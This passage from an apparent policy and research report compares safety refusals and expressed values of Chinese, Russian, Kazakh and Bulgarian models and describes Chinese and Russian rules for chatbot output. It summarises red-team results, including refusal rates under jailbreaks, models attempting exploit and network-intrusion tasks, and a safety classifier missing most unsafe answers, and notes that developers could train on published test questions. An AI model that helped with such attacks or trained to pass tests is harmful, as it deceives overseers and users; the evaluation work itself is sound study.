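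CAISI's later work shows how much the form of a request matters. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave Zhipu's model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to build a working attack on it. The instructions didn't state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none out of ten about 6 percent of the time.

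On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but didn't check whether they were correct, so the results don't show how much they would have helped a user.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, refusing none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (ones with both peaceful and harmful uses). The two sets of cyber results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, didn't state a criminal purpose. SaferAI and CAISI probably used different biology questions, since CAISI's results imply that GLM-5.2 refused at least some of CAISI's.

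Kimi K3 has had a narrower test. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute asked it to build attacks in ExploitBench and to break into a simulated corporate network. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published no refusal rate. They switched off the service filters on the closed American models to measure those models' full ability, so the test can't show whether Kimi K3 refuses less often than those models do.

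The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains another part of these results. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples for Moonshot to copy. This plausibly explains why Kimi K3 lacks the ability, but it doesn't explain missing refusals. Other Chinese models also trail on cyber tests, and Moonshot may have given the subject little attention.

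### Models adapted for Kazakhstan and Bulgaria

Testers can compare a model adapted from open weights with a close relative of its starting model. Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) came close to this comparison in *Qorǵau*, which tested twelve models on several thousand questions in Kazakh and Russian. They based many of the questions on a Chinese safety test and rewrote them to fit local names, history and laws. Each question had three versions: a direct harmful request, a disguised one, and a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

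The table gives the percentage of answers that they counted as safe, for nine of the models.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KazLLM 70B (Kazakhstan) | 88.1 | 87.5 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat version | 88.0 | 85.5 | 95.7 |
| KazLLM 8B (Kazakhstan) | 74.8 | 78.0 | 94.5 |
| Sherkala 8B (for Kazakh, built in the UAE) | 87.1 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 85.9 | 84.7 | 98.3 |
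| Falcon3 10B (UAE) | 87.1 | 84.7 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (China) | 86.2 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | 90.7 | 93.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o (United States) | 95.8 | 87.6 | 95.7 |

The larger KazLLM was about as safe as Meta's chat model of the same size in Kazakh and slightly safer in Russian and English. The smaller KazLLM was 11 points less safe than its Meta counterpart in Kazakh, 7 in Russian and 4 in English. The gap in Kazakh is too large to be due to chance, since the test had more than 3,700 questions in that language.

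The smaller KazLLM did worst in Kazakh, the language its developers most wanted to improve. In the experiment with o1-mini's replies, a student model gave more harmful answers in some languages as its garbled replies became rarer, and something similar may have happened here. A less alarming explanation is that Goloburda and colleagues counted misinformation as unsafe, so a small model that wrote fluent Kazakh but got its facts wrong would lose points even if it didn't help anyone commit a crime.

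Sherkala was also built from Llama 3.1 8B, but it didn't show the same drop. In *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, Koto, Joshi and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Meta's base version on 45.3 billion tokens, mostly Kazakh and English, and then added their own instruction and safety training. The comparison with Meta's chat model shows that local safety training can bring a base model to roughly the level Meta reached with its own. It isn't a before-and-after test, because Sherkala didn't start from the chat model.

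That result isn't fully independent. Ten people, including Koto and Goloburda, co-wrote both papers, so many of Sherkala's developers also designed the test. They had good reason to train Sherkala on the kinds of questions they considered important, and they probably asked the same kinds later in the test.

GPT-4o judged all the answers in the study, including its own. It agreed with human judges on about 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers in each language. An error rate of one in ten matters little for the 11-point gap, but it makes differences of one or two points hard to trust.

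The evidence on BgGPT, a Bulgarian model adapted from Google's Gemma 2, is weaker. *Schützen* (2026) reports that BgGPT answered 98.4 to 99.6 percent of nearly 4,000 Bulgarian questions safely, depending on the model's size. The study didn't test Gemma 2, so it can't show whether the adaptation affected safety. It also has ties to INSAIT, the institute in Sofia that developed BgGPT.

The way the answers were judged is a more serious problem. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to label them as safe or unsafe. They first checked it against human labels on 1,462 Bulgarian answers, and it was right 88 percent of the time. But most of those answers were safe, so a classifier that called everything safe would also have been right most of the time. When accuracy is calculated separately for safe and unsafe answers and then averaged, Llama Guard scored 52.5 percent, while a classifier that called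 everything safe would score 50 percent. The figures imply that Llama Guard caught fewer than one in ten of the unsafe answers, so BgGPT's near-perfect scores may largely reflect its failure to detect them.

All three adapted models in these studies, KazLLM, Sherkala and BgGPT, started from American weights. Neither study tested a model adapted from a Chinese one, such as T-Bank's Russian versions of Qwen, so the results don't show what happens to refusals in those models.

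### Why a low refusal rate doesn't prove distillation

A tester might find that a Chinese model refuses 40 percent of a set of harmful requests and Claude refuses 90 percent. Even if the Chinese developer copied Claude's coding answers, this 50-point gap wouldn't prove that the copying transferred Claude's abilities without its refusals, because the gap could have several other causes.

The developer may have chosen weaker safety training. How much a model refuses is partly a commercial decision, because customers dislike refusals and safety work takes time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, for example, that Zhipu decided in August 2026 to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu added protections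 against malicious requests and limited the most sensitive attack features to approved security partners. If GLM-5.3 refuses more than GLM-5.2 did, this work is the most likely reason, regardless of what either model learned from Claude.

US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of copying by distillation, but the companies' models behaved differently in safety tests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered nearly every malicious request under a common jailbreak, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the requests weren't the same and GLM-5.2 is a year newer.

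Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges with Claude covers 17 days in June and July 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16. If those days were consecutive, almost all of the exchanges came too late to affect GLM-5.2, so nobody can attribute the model's behavior to them. Zhipu may have copied Claude before the period that Anthropic counted.

Another possible reason is that the comparison model has service filters. In its refusal tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI kept the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any. This was a sensible way to measure risk, since it matches what a user of each model would encounter. UK AISI points out that anyone who downloads open weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them.

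However, this set-up is unsuitable for testing what a student model learned, because a student could copy every one of Claude's trained refusals and still refuse less often than Claude with its filters on. A fair test would switch off the filters for both models, which in practice requires the American company's cooperation. The institutes had that cooperation when they tested Kimi K3, but they used it to measure hacking ability.

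The language of the test can reverse the ranking. YandexGPT was the safest of the twelve models in Russian and the least safe in English, with a difference of 13 points. Most of the models built on American weights did best in English. Comparing YandexGPT with Llama in only one language would therefore suggest that one developer had neglected safety, either Yandex (in English) or Meta (in Russian).

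Even a leading American model can have a low refusal rate in a language it knows less well. Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,717 Kazakh prompts for *KZ-SafetyPrompts* on subjects such as self-harm, violence and illegal goods, many in the style of a child or teenager. GPT-4o refused 28.2 percent of them overall, with rates from 5.5 to 53.8 percent depending on the subject. The same results from a Kazakh or Chinese model could easily be mistaken for evidence of lost safeguards.

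Yet Goloburda and colleagues counted 95.8 percent of GPT-4o's Kazakh answers as safe. The two figures measure different things. A model can respond safely to a teenager's question about self-harm by offering support and suggesting where to get help, but a test that counts only refusals would mark that answer as a failure. Goloburda and colleagues also included harmless questions, which make a high safety score easier to reach. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests a model should refuse.

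### What a before-and-after comparison would add

In a before-and-after comparison, a model gets the same requests before and after one stage of training. The developer's country, the model's size and its earlier training don't change between the two tests, so they can't explain a difference in its responses.

T-Bank's second model and its starting model, Qwen3-32B, would suit such a test. A tester could run both on the same computers, with the same settings and no service filters, and ask the questions in Russian, Chinese and English. The questions should include openly malicious requests, jailbreaks and technical tasks with no stated purpose, because GLM-5.2 responded very differently to these three types. They should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to detect whether a model has only become more cautious in general.

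Tests with few questions can also miss real differences between models. If two models each refuse about half of what they are asked, a tester needs roughly 1,600 questions to reliably detect a 5-percentage-point difference in refusal rates, or fewer if the analysis compares the models' answers question by question. CAISI's malicious cyber test had 30 requests, which would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 36 points or more.

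This test would show how T-Bank's training as a whole had changed Qwen's refusals. It wouldn't show which part of the training was responsible. As the laboratory experiments found, further training on harmless text can weaken refusals even when no teacher model wrote it. To measure the effect of a teacher's answers, researchers also need a control model that starts from the same weights and trains on a similar amount of text from another source. The total change then divides into two parts:

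$$r_T - r_0 = (r_T - r_C) + (r_C - r_0)$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's refusal rate, $r_T$ is the rate after training on the teacher's answers, and $r_C$ is the control model's rate. The first term on the right is the effect of using the teacher's text instead of other text, and the second is the effect of further training in general. For example, suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests at the start, 50 percent after training on Claude's coding answers, and 55 percent after training on code written by people. Refusals fall by 30 points with Claude's answers, but they fall by 25 points with the human-written code, so only 5 points come from using Claude's answers.

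For the disputed Chinese models, only the developers can run this comparison. Moonshot would need two versions of a Kimi model, one saved just before it trained on Claude's answers and one saved just after, before any later safety training. Outsiders usually see only the finished model, though developers sometimes release a base version too. Comparing those two would not separate the effects of the copied text from those of the developer's own fine-tuning and safety training. If the copied answers weakened a model's refusals and the developer repaired the damage before release, the finished model could still refuse more than its base version.

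## Comparisons of the values that models express

Refusal tests don't measure the values in a model's ordinary answers, and some researchers outside the United States object to the values they find there. In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, published in a Russian academic journal, Baysha and Trofimov (2026) analyzed a report that ChatGPT wrote about the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since the Maidan protests of 2013–2014. They found a black-and-white story that repeated the negative image of Russia long standard in Western politics, and they objected that ChatGPT presented it as neutral.

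The complaint extends beyond politics. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can write the local language fluently and still apply foreign assumptions when a company uses it for hiring or customer service. This worry is one reason governments pay for national models, but a national model built from a foreign one solves the problem only if it doesn't keep the foreign model's values.

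### Two ways to measure values

Researchers often give models questionnaires that were first written for people. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In one group of its questions, people rate actions such as divorce from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each describes them.

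To compare a model with a person, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used a measure equivalent to

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's rating of item $i$, $h_i$ is the person's, and $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are their average ratings. Suppose a model rates divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment 9, 9 and 3. Its similarity to someone who answers 6, 6 and 3 is 1, the maximum, because both rank the actions the same way. Its similarity to someone who answers 3, 3 and 6 is −1.

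The other method starts with an open request. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked models to describe political figures, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Each description was then shown to the same model in a new conversation, and the model was asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The first prompt resembles normal use and doesn't reveal that it is a test. But because each model rates its own descriptions, two models can get different scores for equally favorable text.

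### Chinese and Russian models on value tests

Haslett and colleagues gave both questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of several thousand people in the two countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity scores were about 0.30 higher with American respondents than with Chinese ones, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The main survey comparison covers 15 models because five refused questions such as the one on abortion. Telling a model that it was from China, or questioning it in Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

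Much of the gap came from a few subjects. The models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about protecting others from harm, while Chinese respondents gave these average ratings. The models and the Americans were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment. The moral questionnaire separates the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much wider margin.

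Russian models don't form a distinct group either. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable choices, for two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values, such as personal freedom and equality. The table shows how often ten of their 20 models picked the second option, averaged over the four roles the models played. The second option was usually the more secular or emancipative one.

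| Model | Developer's country | Second option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 84% |
| T-Pro | Russia | 73% |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | Russia | 68% |
| YandexGPT | Russia | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 66% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 64% |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Russia | 62% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 58% |
| A-vibe | Russia | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 57% |

The American models differ from each other more than the Russian ones do. T-Pro, which T-Bank built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored nine points above Qwen3-Max, but Qwen3-Max wasn't its starting model, so the difference doesn't show what T-Bank changed. No people took the test, so the results can't show whether any of these models resembles the Russian public. Yandex's Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers in all 214 scenarios that both answered, so the two names probably pointed to the same model.

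Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, showed models two rival national accounts of the same historical event and asked which was correct. Sber's GigaChat-Max chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time and over the Chinese one 71 percent of the time. Qwen 2.5 chose the American account over the Chinese one only 31 percent of the time and more often called both equally correct.

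GigaChat may have preferred the writing in the accounts it chose. When the researchers labelled each account with its country, GigaChat chose the American one over the Chinese one only 14 percent of the time and called them equally correct 62 percent of the time. The researchers had used Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini to draft some of the material, which may have made some accounts more persuasive than others. The comparison between the United States and China also covered only 14 events.

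### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl and colleagues found clearer national differences. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, and tagged the figures by the causes they supported or opposed. Western models were relatively favorable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Russian models were relatively favorable to those associated with nationalization and Marxism. Jais and Silma, the models from Arab countries, differed most from the rest and were less favorable to figures associated with equality and human rights.

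The differences were largest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favored Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Chinese models also differed from one another. Baidu's model, which the researchers think was aimed at the domestic market, was more supportive of Chinese values and policies than Alibaba's Qwen.

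These findings don't contradict those of Haslett and colleagues. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each cause, so their results show how models differ from one another, not how closely any model's views match those of a human population. A Chinese model can share American views on divorce and still describe a Hong Kong activist less warmly than an American model does. Developers may be adjusting their models' politics while leaving their views on private morality mostly unchanged, although neither study tested this.

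### The language of the question

The same model can also express different political views in different languages. *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 on a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov gave the model the English text and asked, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, for a translation, a political analysis and an account of the signatories.

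In Russian, ChatGPT called the statement's signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" of an elected leader. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and treated the statement as a classic example of restraining power from below. Both analyses gave the same basic facts, such as the statement's date and Zelensky's 73 percent share of the vote.

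Smirnov held only one conversation in each language, so some of the contrast may be due to chance. ChatGPT also translated the statement before analyzing it, and its word choices may have influenced the analysis. Smirnov favors the explanation that Russian-language text about these groups comes disproportionately from state media and allied outlets, while Ukrainian text comes more from reform-minded media and the groups themselves. A more charitable reading is that the model adapted to its audience. Either way, the result complicates Baysha and Trofimov's complaint, because ChatGPT gave a Russian speaker an analysis close to the Russian government's view.

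Language mattered much less in the everyday scenarios. When Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same items in English and Russian, their scores differed by only about three points out of 100 on average. Ten of the 11 were slightly more emancipative in Russian, the opposite of what one would expect if Russian text brought out more traditional values.

Tests of models' attitudes toward countries gave mixed results on whether the language of the prompt matters. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of disputes. Mistral 7B, a French model, disfavored France when prompted in English but favored it when prompted in French. Chinese prompts had no consistent effect across the seven models. Language may matter most when the two sides of a conflict write about it in different languages.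 A tester who compares a national model in Russian with its foreign source in English could therefore mistake an effect of language for a change in values.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can change with small differences in wording and can differ from what it writes in longer, free-form answers. Didenko and colleagues describe the more basic problem that models agreeing with a statement tend to agree with its opposite too, which suggests a habit of agreeing more than a stable value. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so across several questionnaires their scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For 56 language models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81.

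Some studies guard against parts of this problem. Haslett and colleagues used a similarity measure that removes a general tendency to give high ratings. Their main result held on both questionnaires, in both languages, and whether they gave the model a Chinese identity, an American one or none, but they didn't test reworded questions. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries and also asked which one had acted *less* justifiably. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answer, as a consistent respondent should.

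Didenko and colleagues varied the topic, the language, the randomness of the model's output and the role it played. The models' ranking was more stable than chance would predict, but their scores changed a great deal. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 percent of the time when acting for a user and 80 percent when judging someone else's behavior. T-Lite, T-Bank's smaller model, moved between 19th and 4th place on the emancipative scale depending on its role. The researchers didn't rephrase the prompts, and they kept the options in a fixed order in the main test, so a model biased toward second options would look more liberal. Single scores and small differences in rank therefore mean little. The American lean of all 20 models in the study by Haslett and colleagues is better supported because it is large and persisted through several changes to the test.

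### Why models might share values

Haslett and colleagues suggest three explanations for why Chinese models lean toward American values. The first is distillation, since a model trained on another model's outputs may absorb its values along with its skills.

The second explanation is shared web text. About half of the text on the web is in English, by one estimate they cite. Developers everywhere want as much text as they can get, so they pretrain on many of the same pages, and their models could end up with similar values even if no developer copied another. This explanation partly overlaps with distillation, because web pages now contain many chatbot answers.

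The third possible explanation is similar preference training. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an emphasis on harmlessness would raise ratings for statements about protecting others. Such training explains the models' acceptance of casual sex less well.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
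| Distillation | Students with the same starting model diverge when their teachers hold opposite values |
| Shared web text | Base models lean American before any fine-tuning |
| Similar preference training | The lean appears only after preference training, even if the developer used no foreign model's answers |

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these tests. They trained Llama teachers to side with opposing groups in American opinion surveys, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Students trained on these answers leaned toward their own teacher's group in every combination tested, including those with Qwen and OLMo students. This resembles subliminal learning, but across model families, and shows that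 copying a foreign model's mathematics answers can also transfer some of its opinions. The effect on a large commercial model could be much weaker, because the researchers gave the teachers strong opposing views and used small base models as students.

Bladon and Bent compared base models with the chat versions their developers made. They measured favorability toward China as the log odds that a model would side with it. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral, while Alibaba's chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Across the seven model families, the training that turned base models into chat models moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

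The Qwen result is strong evidence that web text alone didn't produce that model's favoritism toward China. It provides little evidence about the American lean on divorce or harm, which Bladon and Bent didn't test. A base model may also have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and preference training can exaggerate an imbalance in the data. When most of the training answers to a set of questions came from one group, the models chose that group's answers even more often than those answers appeared in the data, unless the models reasoned before answering. Preference data with a mild American lean could therefore produce a strongly American-leaning model.

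According to *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025), developers of all Arabic-specific models except ALLaM and Fanar instilled values through fine-tuning alone, without preference training, and often used machine-translated data. Jais, one of the models without preference training, was among the least Western that Buyl and colleagues tested, even though translated answers might be expected to carry Western values. The lack of preference training could explain this result, but so could the Arabic text in Jais's pretraining data.

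A national developer can replace inherited values, but some methods work better than others. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of fine-tuning on balanced answers brought a Llama model close to neutral, however partisan it had been. A common form of preference training on the same balanced mix left most of the original leaning in place. T-Bank's models would be good for testing such inheritance, because T-Pro and its starting model could be given the same questions in Russian. Sber has published the base model and training checkpoints of GigaChat 3.5, so a tester could learn when values first appear by measuring the probability that each version assigns to each answer on the World Values Survey.

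## What governments require national models to say and refuse

A developer that borrows a foreign model may have to change the model's answers to satisfy the government at home. China sets numerical pass marks for refusals that a company must meet before offering a chatbot to the public. Russia passed its first law on large AI models in July 2026 and will give privileges to developers whose models pass a test of "traditional values". In both countries, companies also censor subjects that aren't named in any law.

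### China's rules for public chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. The same sentence also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography.

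The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion also has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the company sends its assessment and test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can put its own questions to the model before the national office decides. A company that only connects its app to a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

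The measures don't specify how a company can prove that its model complies. China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out how in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept its risk categories and largely the same tests. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications for registration.

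TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
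| Failure to meet the needs of specialized services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine, for example |

The first category combines political constraints with some harm refusals, so a high overall score doesn't show how a model does on either. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer. TC260-003 mentions malware, biological weapons and chemical weapons in its general remarks but sets no pass mark for them. A model could therefore pass every test and still attempt the hacking tasks that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 never refused in the US government's evaluation.

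### A compliance test with numbers

The company writes three banks of questions. The largest must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. A second bank has at least 500 questions the model must refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories.

The third bank also has at least 500 questions, which the model must *not* refuse. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, as well as personal matters such as gender and health. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail this test.

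Suppose a company draws the smallest permitted samples for a new chatbot and gets these results:

| Test | Questions asked | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%), pass |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%), pass |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%), fail |

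The chatbot is too evasive, because it was allowed to refuse at most 15 of the last 300 questions. If the company then trains it to answer more freely, refusals of permitted questions might fall to 12, but refusals of forbidden ones might also fall to 282. The chatbot would then fail the second test instead, which requires at least 285 refusals.

Chance also affects the result. A model that would refuse only 93 percent of all such forbidden questions has about a 10 percent chance of passing on one random sample of 300. A company that drew five samples would have about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. Because the company writes the questions and runs the tests, officials' own questioning is an important check.

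The limit on refusals gives companies a reason to train models to give approved answers instead of refusing. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 censors mostly with stock statements rather than refusals, as one would expect under such a rule. DeepSeek hasn't said whether it trained R1 with these tests in mind.

### Foreign models and foreign text under the Chinese rules

The Interim Measures require companies to use foundation models from lawful sources, which doesn't exclude foreign ones. TC260-003 was stricter, requiring companies that built on someone else's model to choose one already registered with the authorities. Alibaba had registered Qwen but Meta hadn't registered Llama, so the rule effectively kept Llama out of public chatbots in China.

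Distillation can get around a rule like this, because the student's weights belong to the Chinese company even if an American model wrote the training text. The company still has to check that text under TC260-003, which requires people to review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. A sample of 4,000 can therefore include up to 160 unacceptable items. A collection of Claude's coding answers would pass easily, even with a few frank answers about Chinese politics mixed in. The company would then have to remove any frankness the model had learned before testing its refusals.

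Two more recent changes leave this system in place. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI promises support for research and calls for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but doesn't add a list of forbidden answers. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would require chatbots that imitate human personalities to be trained on data that conforms to core socialist values.

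### What Chinese companies decide for themselves

Neither the Interim Measures nor TC260-003 names Tiananmen Square or the Great Leap Forward. Companies have to work out which events count as harming the national image and write their own lists of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They have more reason to block too much than too little, because blocking too little risks their registration, while blocking too much mostly annoys users as long as the company stays under the 5 percent limit on refusals in a test it wrote itself.

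Companies also choose how far to build political constraints into a model's weights. Under TC260-003, they should treat the safety of answers as a main criterion during training, and under the Interim Measures, further training is one remedy when a model produces illegal content. But the legal duty concerns what users in China receive, which a company can also control with service filters. No Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to make downloaded copies of R1 avoid the subject of Taiwan when people run them outside China.

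### How Russia's bill changed between March and July

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published its first AI bill on 18 March 2026. The bill created two labels for large models, "sovereign" and "national". According to Maksimenko and Polevaya (2026), two lawyers at the Russian firm KKMP, a model could carry either label only if Russian citizens and companies carried out all development and training in Russia, on datasets that Russians had assembled there. Another law firm, BGP Litigation, noted that the conditions for the two labels were identical.

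The March bill would also have regulated chatbot output directly. Companies that run AI services would have had to install mechanisms to limit material that breaks Russian law. They would have shared liability for unlawful results they knew or should have known were possible, unless they had taken every measure to prevent them.

Businesses objected most strongly to the conditions for the two labels. They told the government that no Russian model could meet them all because every model used foreign components and open datasets, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*. The government gave way, dropping the limits on training data by 21 May, as National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. In June it cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and no longer required all the developers to be Russian citizens. It also removed a third category, "trusted"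 models, planned for government systems and critical infrastructure.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the shorter bill on 8 July. The bill no longer included liability provisions, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July as Law No. 243-FZ, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The provisions on the two labels take effect on 1 March 2027, so no model has either label yet.

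| | March bill, both labels | Law, "national" model | Law, "sovereign" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian citizens and companies | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control, at every stage |
| Foreign models as components | Ruled out in effect | Allowed under an open-source license | Not allowed |
| Origin of training data | Russia only | No limit | No limit |
| Reproducibility | No rule | No rule | Developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training |

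The law applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Both labels also require the developer to process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centers in Russia, and to show that the model conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Control means more than half of the company's votes, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

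### What "national" means for a model built on Qwen

"National" therefore has a narrower meaning in Russian law than "presented as the country's own", but it still allows foreign weights. T-Bank's models, which started from Qwen, could qualify as national but not as sovereign, because T-Bank can't repeat Alibaba's training.

*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that two large Russian developers, Yandex and MTS, built models on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex used the weights of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to build YandexGPT 5 Pro, and MTS based its Cotype models on successive versions of Qwen. An industry source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sber's model met the conditions for a sovereign model, while Yandex's model met those for a national one. Sber trains GigaChat's weights from scratch, and the law doesn't appear to penalize Sber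 for following the design of DeepSeek's network.

These conditions cover who builds a model and from which components. The government dropped the rule on training data, so a developer could apparently train a model on answers written by DeepSeek or ChatGPT and still call it sovereign. Unless the government treats a teacher model's answers as a foreign component, a sovereign model may have learned just as many foreign habits as a national one. The experiments on distillation suggest that such habits can pass from one model to another through text alone.

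### Russia's values test

Putin has argued that a model trained on "alien values" passes them on to people without their noticing, and that Russia must therefore control how its own models behave. On 2 December 2026, Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that, by Rapoport's count, more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

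The Russian government hasn't yet settled how to test a model's values. In August the plan was for accredited laboratories to question the models and try to get around their safeguards, and for the Ministry of Digital Development to make the final decision. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, report that the ministry was drafting the rules with the FSB security service and the agency responsible for technical security. Developers would have had to disclose how they filter answers.

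The independent channel TV Rain found a more detailed draft decree on the government's website on 30 November. It assigns the checks to a single body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, at the federal government's expense. A company would have to disclose its model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model through its API. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference material, partly with the help of other AI models. The ministry plans for the decree to take effect on 1 March 2027.

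Under the draft, the test questions would be public and would change no more than once a year. Publishing them would let outsiders see what the state considers a correct answer. Developers could also train their models on the questions, and a pass would then be little evidence of how a model answers anything else. Developers in China can prepare in much the same way because they write the questions themselves.

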